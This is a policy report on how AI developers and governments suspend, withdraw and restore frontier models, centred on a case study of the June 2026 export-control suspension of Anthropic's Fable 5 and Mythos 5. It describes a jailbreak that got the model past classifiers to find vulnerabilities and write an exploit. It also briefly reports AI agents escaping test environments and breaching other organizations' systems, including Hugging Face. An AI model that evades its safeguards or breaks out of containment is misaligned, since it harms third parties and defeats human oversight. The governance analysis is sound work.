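In its proposal, Anthropic makes one commitment on speed, which is to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity" for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. The company also said it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. The commitment gives no number of hours, and it applies only after the company has confirmed the severity, so a long dispute over severity could delay the response. A preliminary mitigation could also be a new filter that leaves access otherwise unchanged.

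Anthropic said it was drafting a shared version of the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, evaluators score four very similar factors from zero to three and combine them into a rating from low to critical. The outlet had no confirmation that the Forum based its framework on Anthropic's draft, so it is unclear whether this is the one Anthropic promised.

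The Forum's common scale should help companies and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. But neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari, in *Explained*, mentions a response time when describing the framework. Two developers could agree that a jailbreak was critical and still respond at very different speeds. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

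### Company policies on models already in use

Many AI companies have published safety policies that set out when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight include conditions for halting development plans. A deployment plan concerns a future release, so these counts don't show how many companies have promised to withdraw a model that people are already using.

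The difference matters because companies also evaluate models after release and may find a dangerous capability then. The wording in the first four rows below is from policies that METR quotes as they stood in December 2025. The last row is from Anthropic's June 2026 post.

| Company | Operative words | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until safeguards are sufficient | What happens if tests find the capability after release |
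| Meta | "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and mitigation fails | Whether users keep access to a model already released |
| Amazon | "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" after a model crosses a threshold | Whether those safeguards include ending access |
| Microsoft | Risk levels serve for "informing decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | Which decision follows from which level |
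| Anthropic | "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" for the most severe jailbreaks | How long confirmation may take and whether access ends |

Only Anthropic's wording clearly applies to a model in public use, and there Anthropic commits to mitigation without specifying withdrawal. Other parts of a policy may fill such gaps. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and responding to critical safety incidents, and reporting them externally.

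OpenAI is also rewriting its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). METR quotes the version last updated in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on August 18. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and another might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), focuses on stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process", which is a different problem from withdrawing a public model.

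Even a written trigger can be ambiguous. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach its "high" level for cybersecurity risk. Safety experts claimed that this level required safeguards against misaligned behavior, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. If a policy doesn't settle such questions in advance, people will argue about them during an incident while the model stays available.

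A company has more time to debate whether a model is safe enough before releasing it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a release in November 2026 to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. If Anthropic had found the same weakness after release, it would have had to either interrupt service or leave the danger in place during the six weeks of preparation.

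### Evidence for restoring access

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the immediate harm, from remediation, which fixes its cause. Closing an abuser's account may contain an incident in minutes, while retraining the model can take weeks. The provider should restore access only after remediation, so it needs evidence that the fix stops the original failure and close variants of it, and hasn't created new problems.

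The evidence Anthropic published when it restored Fable 5 is strongest on the original failure. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. At a block rate of exactly 99 percent, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, so the success rate alone may overstate the danger. But testing one technique provides little evidence of how well the classifier blocks others.

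Anthropic also disclosed that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Legitimate users can therefore regain access to a model but still lose part of what they used it for.

A provider can restore access in stages to look for problems that its tests missed. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a group of government-approved US organizations, and it restored Fable 5 on its own services before cloud platforms. IT Brief UK reports a similar approach inside OpenAI, which paused an internal deployment, built better safeguards and then restored limited access. The new controls were deliberately strict at first, and OpenAI later relaxed them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

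The early stages of restoring access have to be large enough to reveal a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, a first stage of 1,000 sessions has less than a 10 percent chance of showing it. To be 95 percent confident that the fault appears in no more than one in 10,000 sessions, a provider needs about 30,000 sessions without it. This calculation assumes that the first users resemble later ones. A trial limited to trusted organizations can reveal accidental failures but gives little evidence about determined attackers.

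The people who built the fix shouldn't be the only ones to check it, since they want it to work and may share the blind spot that caused the failure. O'Brien and colleagues recommend involving outside auditors and teams that deliberately attack the model. For Fable 5, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong. An outside test is better evidence than a company's own, though this result comes through the company's account. Good safeguards also may not be enough to keep access open, because the government imposed its restrictions on foreign nationals while the old safeguards were in place.

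Some withdrawn models should not be restored. O'Brien and colleagues set an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, and recommend retiring it if no reliable fix exists. A provider that sets these conditions before an incident will find them easier to keep when customers ask for the model back.

### Incentives against withdrawal

Those customers are one reason a company may hesitate to withdraw a model. The company loses revenue while the model is unavailable, some users move permanently to a competitor, and businesses whose products break may sue. The pressure to keep a model available grows over time as more businesses build on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

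A company also bears much less of the harm from delay than from a false withdrawal, because the victims of an attack are often strangers. In the browsing-tool example, the provider should withdraw first if an alarm has more than a 25 percent chance of being real. If it counts only a tenth of the harm from delay, its threshold rises to 77 percent. A provider that honestly calculated its own interests would then keep the tool running through many alarms that justify a withdrawal.

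Contracts can remove some of the pressure against withdrawing a system. A guarantee that a service will be available 99.9 percent of the time allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so almost any safety withdrawal would breach it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for safety withdrawals and clear terms on refunds or credits. They also suggest that companies pool the risk, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Suppose ten developers each face a one-in-ten chance per year of having to withdraw a model at a cost of $100 million. Average contributions of $10 million each per year could cover the pool's expected losses. The pool would need rules to stop careless members from relying on the others' money.

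Competition is harder to deal with. If a company withdraws a model and half of the abusers move to a rival model with the same flaw, the withdrawal prevents at most half of the harm, and the rival gains customers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to share information about dangers through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, within the limits of antitrust law. In their scenario of the model that takes computing power, the developer also asks competitors to deny internet access to any existing model trained with more than 70 percent as much computing power as its own, until someone has designed a test for the same behavior.

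Competitors could refuse such a request, so O'Brien and colleagues also consider penalties for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly, and financial incentives for those that prepare. Penalties would make companies bear some of the consequences of their delays. They might also lead companies to withdraw models on weak evidence of danger, unless regulators judged each decision by what the company knew at the time.

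## Legal and contractual powers to withdraw AI access

Regulators can punish a company for keeping a dangerous model available only if some law requires the company to withdraw it. The European Union has gone furthest in writing such a law. Its AI Act requires providers of some systems to take unsafe ones out of use and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand the same for general-purpose models. In the United States, the main federal tool is export control law, which Congress wrote for a different purpose. Providers everywhere carry out most withdrawals under their own contracts.

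### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

"Withdrawal" has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in everyday English. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, defines it as a measure that aims to stop a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to achieve the "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the ..." of a system that deployers already have. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes.

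Revoking access is closer to what the EU AI Act calls a recall than to what it calls a withdrawal. If a company has sold hiring software to 200 employers through a distributor, a withdrawal stops the distributor from supplying any more employers, while a recall disables the software for the 200 who already have it.

Withdrawal stops new supply of a model, while recall targets existing use. For a hosted model the two are nearly the same, because a provider that closes its API ends both. With open weights, a developer can withdraw a model by taking down the file, but a recall has to reach copies on other people's computers. The definition of recall covers any measure *aiming* to disable use, so a developer that asked every user to delete the file might satisfy it even if most copies kept running.

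Both definitions refer to an "AI system", but under the Act Claude and GPT are general-purpose AI *models*, from which companies build systems. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows. If the Commission demanded that a provider recall a model, the provider could dispute whether it had to disable only its own chatbot or every application other companies had built on the model.

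### The duty to correct a high-risk system

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to respond to problems without waiting for a regulator. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers and importers. If the system endangers people, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

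The words "has reason to consider" prevent a provider from ignoring evidence and then pleading ignorance. But the trigger is a breach of the Act rather than danger, so faulty paperwork on a harmless system could set it off, and a system that met every requirement could still be dangerous. The provider chooses among the four remedies, at least at first, and the article sets no deadline in hours or days.

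This duty isn't yet in force. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 20*, it takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began earlier, on August 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms. The central power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request measures to reduce a danger, but only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Oddly,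 the article sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, which are harsher measures.

The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a provider might promise to remove a tool so that the rest of the model can stay on sale.

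Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned a tenth of its turnover from one model's European customers, a 3 percent fine would equal a little over three and a half months of that revenue. A company that expected to spend a year in dispute might therefore find it cheaper to keep the model running, unless it feared further fines or damage to its reputation.

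The European Commission gained a faster power on August 10, when new procedural rules entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 5(3) of these rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

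| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Possible result | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal, disablement or recall | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | August 2, 2026 |
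| Interim order (Article 5(3) of the procedural rules) | Commission | Urgency, risk of serious damage and apparent infringement | Measures including a bar on making a model available | August 10, 2026 |

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have used any of its powers to withdraw a model, but it has formally requested information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

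The inquiry narrowed in the autumn to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the case in mid-October. In early November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that information requests are always the first step and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

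Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The article suggests that this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal would be an awkward remedy, because a company can't take a model off the market if it never put it there. The Commission would have to demand changes to the testing instead.

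Another limit is how the Act identifies the most dangerous models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but Ansari points out that this threshold ignores computing done after release. A model trained below that threshold can become more capable when it reasons for longer or works with tools. The Commission could still request its withdrawal under Article 93, but could not rely on the presumption to show that the model posed a systemic risk.

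### Export control in the United States

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department can require a license to export goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. An export can also happen within the United States. An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the same room has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's country.

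The department can act by publishing a rule or by writing to a single company. In August 2022 it told the chipmaker Nvidia that exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China required a license, effective immediately. The department doesn't have to hold a hearing before it sends such a letter, and it can use this power much faster than any power in the EU AI Act can be used. The 2018 Act also exempts these decisions from most ordinary rules on public comment and court review, which makes them hard to challenge.

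Export control law regulates transfers, and a customer who sends questions to a hosted model never receives the weights. The Commerce Department has long held that running software remotely on an American server is not in itself an export of that software. A government that wants to restrict hosted access therefore has to argue that the service transfers controlled technology in some other way, such as through the model's answers.

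Export controls also restrict access by nationality and destination, so they are poorly suited to withdrawing a model that is unsafe for everyone. They give the government no direct way to withdraw a model from American users. The June 2026 order to Anthropic applied only to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access as a side effect.

### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither statute creates an agency that can order a model off the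 market.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required that, before training a covered model, developers be able to shut it down completely wherever it was under their control. The law that replaced the bill requires developers to report dangerous incidents to the state but lets them decide how to respond.

A state can still go to court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about safety. A court can order a defendant to stop unlawful conduct, and such an order could in principle restrict a model. The state would first have to persuade a judge, which could take months.

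### Suspension clauses

A provider can usually ban a customer without relying on a statute, because the customer has already agreed to terms that allow it. OpenAI's terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024 let the company suspend an account if the user broke its rules, if the law required it, or if the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. Users who thought the suspension was a mistake could appeal to the support team.

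Business customers tend to get more notice. Google Cloud's standard terms have long given customers 24 hours to correct a violation after Google notifies them, but allow immediate suspension to protect Google's systems or comply with the law. For designated advanced models, Google adds the consent and revocation terms that Ansari lists. In its 2025 commercial terms, Anthropic promised to make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, though Ansari found no documented appeal.

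These clauses are better suited to a customer's misconduct than to a flaw that affects everyone. In its 2024 terms, OpenAI promised advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments if it discontinued a service. In an emergency, attackers could also learn from advance notice how long they had before access ended. A contract that covered both misconduct and widespread flaws would let the provider withdraw access first and explain within a fixed time.

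An appeal to the provider's own support team is also a weak safeguard. The reviewers work for the company that made the decision, and a suspension clause does not require them to respond before the customer's business suffers. The clause does not protect the public either, because it allows the provider to suspend access but does not require it to.

### Developers, regulators and courts

Developers have the strongest claim to act first because they hold the logs, operate the controls and can suspend a tool within minutes. But they have a commercial incentive to wait, and they may know less about their systems than their access suggests. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

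A regulator loses no revenue when it withdraws a model, and it can treat competitors alike. But it depends on others for information. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies must report serious ones to it. A regulator in that position would often be too late to order the first withdrawal and would be more useful for extending a withdrawal or forcing a reluctant company to act.

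Technology companies object more to the terms of such a power than to its existence. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association, asked the Commission to delete the interim-measures article from the draft rules. It argued that the AI Act allows interim orders only against AI systems and that procedural rules can't create a wider power. It also warned that withdrawing a model could disrupt many applications built on it, and could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

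The legal point has some force, because the Commission adopted the rules under provisions on evaluations and fines, and neither subject obviously includes emergency withdrawals. But Article 93 already covers the withdrawal and recall of models, so the interim power changes when and how the Commission can act more than what it can act against. Only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question.

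As a fallback, CCIA Europe asked for a right to be heard and for evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final text of the article includes neither, though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a general right to a hearing before an adverse decision. The association modeled its request on the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which lets authorities postpone the hearing in urgent cases. Adopting that model would therefore have given companies a prompt review without delaying the response to a real emergency.

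CCIA Europe had more success in extending the deadline for replying to preliminary findings in fine proceedings. The draft allowed at least 14 days, the association asked for four weeks and up to two months in complex cases, and the final minimum is 21 days. That period is reasonable before a fine, but requiring it before a withdrawal would leave people exposed to an unsafe system for three more weeks.

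Courts are the most independent of the three, but they mostly act after access has been withdrawn. Under *Recital 169* of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Court of Justice can review every Commission decision. A company may win there long after its customers have moved to other providers.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could also cut off a developer that refused an order. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who propose that these companies keep records, verify compliance and enforce rules for governments. But cloud companies have their own commercial interests and can't reach models that people run on their own machines.

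The most workable arrangement is probably to divide the power by time, since each party is strongest at a different moment. The developer could suspend access at once, the regulator could impose or extend a suspension for a few weeks, and a court could decide whether it lasted longer. The Commission's interim power lacks the time limit this arrangement requires, because Article 5(3) sets no expiry date for orders.

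### A proposal for revocable deployment certificates

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that an AI system should need a certificate before anyone uses it in a high-risk setting, much as an aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness. The proposal is a single-author "paper blueprint" that no regulator has adopted, and the paper includes no trial of the scheme.

An assessor would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system would pass only if its lowest score reached a threshold set for the country and the type of use. With a threshold of 60, a hospital system that scored 55 on human control would fail, even if its other scores were 90, 85, 80 and 88. The specification is flawed because Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet the rule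 requires a high score. The rule works only if a higher score means less risk.

The certificate would carry an expiry date. A certifier could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, or if the certifier discovered false evidence, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or a regulator raised the threshold. The revocation would appear in a public log that a hospital or an insurer could check automatically.

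Because each certificate covers one use in one place, a regulator could end a model's use in intensive care and leave it running in the hospital's billing office. But revoking a certificate doesn't switch the model off, so it takes effect only if the hospital checks the log and complies. Web certificates had the same weakness when browsers skipped the check. Saparning relies on insurers to pressure hospitals by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

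The proposal would let regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators each revoke an authorization. That reduces the risk that nobody acts but increases the risk of a mistaken revocation. If each of the three had a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly revoking an authorization, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 5.9 percent. The proposal has no procedure for appealing any of their decisions.

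### A proposal for legal revocation down a chain of agents

Blycha and colleagues address who has to pay for what an agent does after its owner has revoked its authority, a question that technical controls leave open. In common-law countries, telling an agent to stop ends its actual authority. But a person who dealt with the agent in good faith, without knowing its authority had ended, can still hold the owner to the deal because the agent appeared to be authorized.

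Suppose a company revokes its purchasing agent's authority at 10:00, the agent orders 40 laptops at 10:03, and the supplier learns of the revocation at 10:05. The company may have to pay for the laptops. An agent that deals with hundreds of suppliers could create many such debts in five minutes.

Under the proposal, a public registry would link every agent to a legally responsible person. A contract, written partly as ordinary text and partly as code, would set out what the agent may do, and a gate at each company would check every action against the contract. Revoking the main agent's authority would invalidate all the credentials derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, and the system would notify the gates of the companies the agent dealt with. A gate that was not notified would stop accepting the credential when it expired.

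The parties could agree in advance that a revocation counts as notice as soon as the registry records it. In the example, if the registry recorded it at 10:01, the supplier could no longer enforce the 10:03 order. The parties could also agree on who bears losses in the minutes before that, or on narrowing the agent's authority when ending it would cost too much. The system would record when the authority legally ended and when the agent stopped, so the parties could measure the delay afterwards.

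The contract can also delay revocation. Blycha and colleagues allow the parties to agree on periods for giving notice or remedying a breach, which must end before revocation takes effect. A week-long remedy period that does little harm when a payment is late would leave the agent authorized for the whole week if the breach were a cyberattack. The parties would need to exempt dangerous conduct from any such period.

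The scheme binds only companies that join it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that, for everyone else, a legislature would have to decide whether an entry in the registry counts as notice. An agent could also keep dealing with businesses that have no gate. The proposal has no formal threat model and has not been tested with real companies.

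## Case report: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was the first use of US export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The two products share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its June 30 post, which it updated the next day.

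| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon warns US officials of a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The department approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations |
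| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow |

Some secondary accounts give an earlier return date. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that both models returned after six days with new nationality checks for users, but its editors noted that their link to Anthropic's announcement was broken. Anthropic's post contradicts that date, and Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 returned on July 1 without a US-only restriction. The status records collected in Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* show that the suspension lasted 19 days.

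### The hours before the cutoff

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and resells its models. It called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies had also called by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

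A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic kept them running until the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Anthropic posted a notice headed "We've suspended access" at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). But the software developer Willison (2026), in *13th June 2026*, wrote that he could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's app and coding tool at 9:01 p.m. His script sent the API a short request about once a minute, and one request succeeded just before 9:58 before the next failed at 9:59. His access ended 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order and more than an hour after the notice. His test can't show when every user lost access, though Axios also puts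 the cutoff at about 10 p.m.

If Fable 5 was unsafe from its release, the exposure window lasted a little over three days. Only about a twentieth of that time fell between the order and the cutoff, so a faster cutoff would have shortened the window by a few hours. Finding the bypass before release would have prevented the exposure entirely, but Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew of the planned release and did not object.

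The suspension also affected companies that offered the models through their own services. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day across Copilot, its coding assistant. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that the web-hosting company Netlify, which runs a gateway to AI models, told customers at 4:25 the next morning that requests for Fable 5 were failing. Netlify marked the incident resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before the model returned, so a reseller's status page does not always show whether access is back.

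None of these notices gives the minute Amazon's customers lost access, so the full exposure window could be longer than Willison's test suggests.

### Why Americans lost access too

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required Anthropic to get a license before transferring either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the order.

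Anthropic could have partly met the first condition by blocking connections from abroad. Meeting the second required knowing which users inside the United States were foreign, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify that in real time. The order took effect immediately, and violating it could bring criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic could not keep serving everyone while it built a way to check.

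Even if perfectly enforced, the order would have left the bypass open to every American user. It also barred Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from working with the models. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complained about this restriction in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, calling the order "not well thought-out". According to the report, he is among the experts who favor export controls on advanced AI.

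Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American institutions, to use Mythos 5 (Ozkan, 2026, *US lifts block on Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model*). A provider can enforce such an allowlist without knowing the nationality of the general public. It is unclear how much of the two weeks went into drawing up the list, because Anthropic was also negotiating over safeguards. If the company and the government had agreed on a list before the release, some defenders might have kept access to the model throughout.

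### Amazon's finding

Amazon's researchers used a prompting technique to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards were supposed to block. On June 12 Anthropic described these vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a June 30 post, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

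Anthropic reports that it repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

These results support Anthropic's claim that the output in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could unlock, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can do doesn't test how much more Fable 5 would do on a harder target once past its safeguards. Anthropic also says the technique exposed no capability unique to the Mythos models, but its post doesn't describe a test on harder targets.

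Anthropic's explanation depends on how it had set its classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets a request in the margin past the classifiers but doesn't unlock the dangerous behavior they are meant to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies Amazon's technique as minor and says nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30.

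On this account, a bypass can be real without being dangerous. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Her opinion is the most useful outside one in the dispute because she had seen the report, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

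### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons, and some had little to do with Amazon's technique. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, wrote that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and cited laws on technology useful to foreign military intelligence. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named a kind of risk without describing any facts. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details.

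David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller account on X the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that the bypass was serious because it let people operate Mythos, which Anthropic itself had lobbied for regulators to treat as a cyberweapon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports both this argument and Anthropic's reply that the bypass was narrow.

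A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic's leaders were available. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch within 15 minutes.

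Officials may also have suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributes this to one unnamed person and says it is unclear how the White House learned of it. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. The suspicion would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, since a way around Fable 5's safeguards doesn't give anyone a Mythos account. Outsiders had already reached an earlier restricted Mythos model in April by using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware.

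Much of the argument is about what a developer should do while the severity of a finding is still in dispute. The commentator thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies that there was any jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. One practical reason is that Anthropic would probably have kept more control over when to bring the model back if it had paused it voluntarily, whereas after the order it needed the government's permission. The argument against is that a company that withdraws a product whenever an official asks, without seeing the evidence, gives officials a power that no statute grants them. Anthropic's stated position is that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

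### Changes before the return

The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so diverting a request may not prevent the behavior that Amazon reported. The measure makes more sense as protection against misuse of capabilities that Opus 4.8 doesn't share with Fable 5.

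Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter of June 30, which is quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. These promises came at the same time as the classifier, so nobody outside the talks can tell which persuaded officials.

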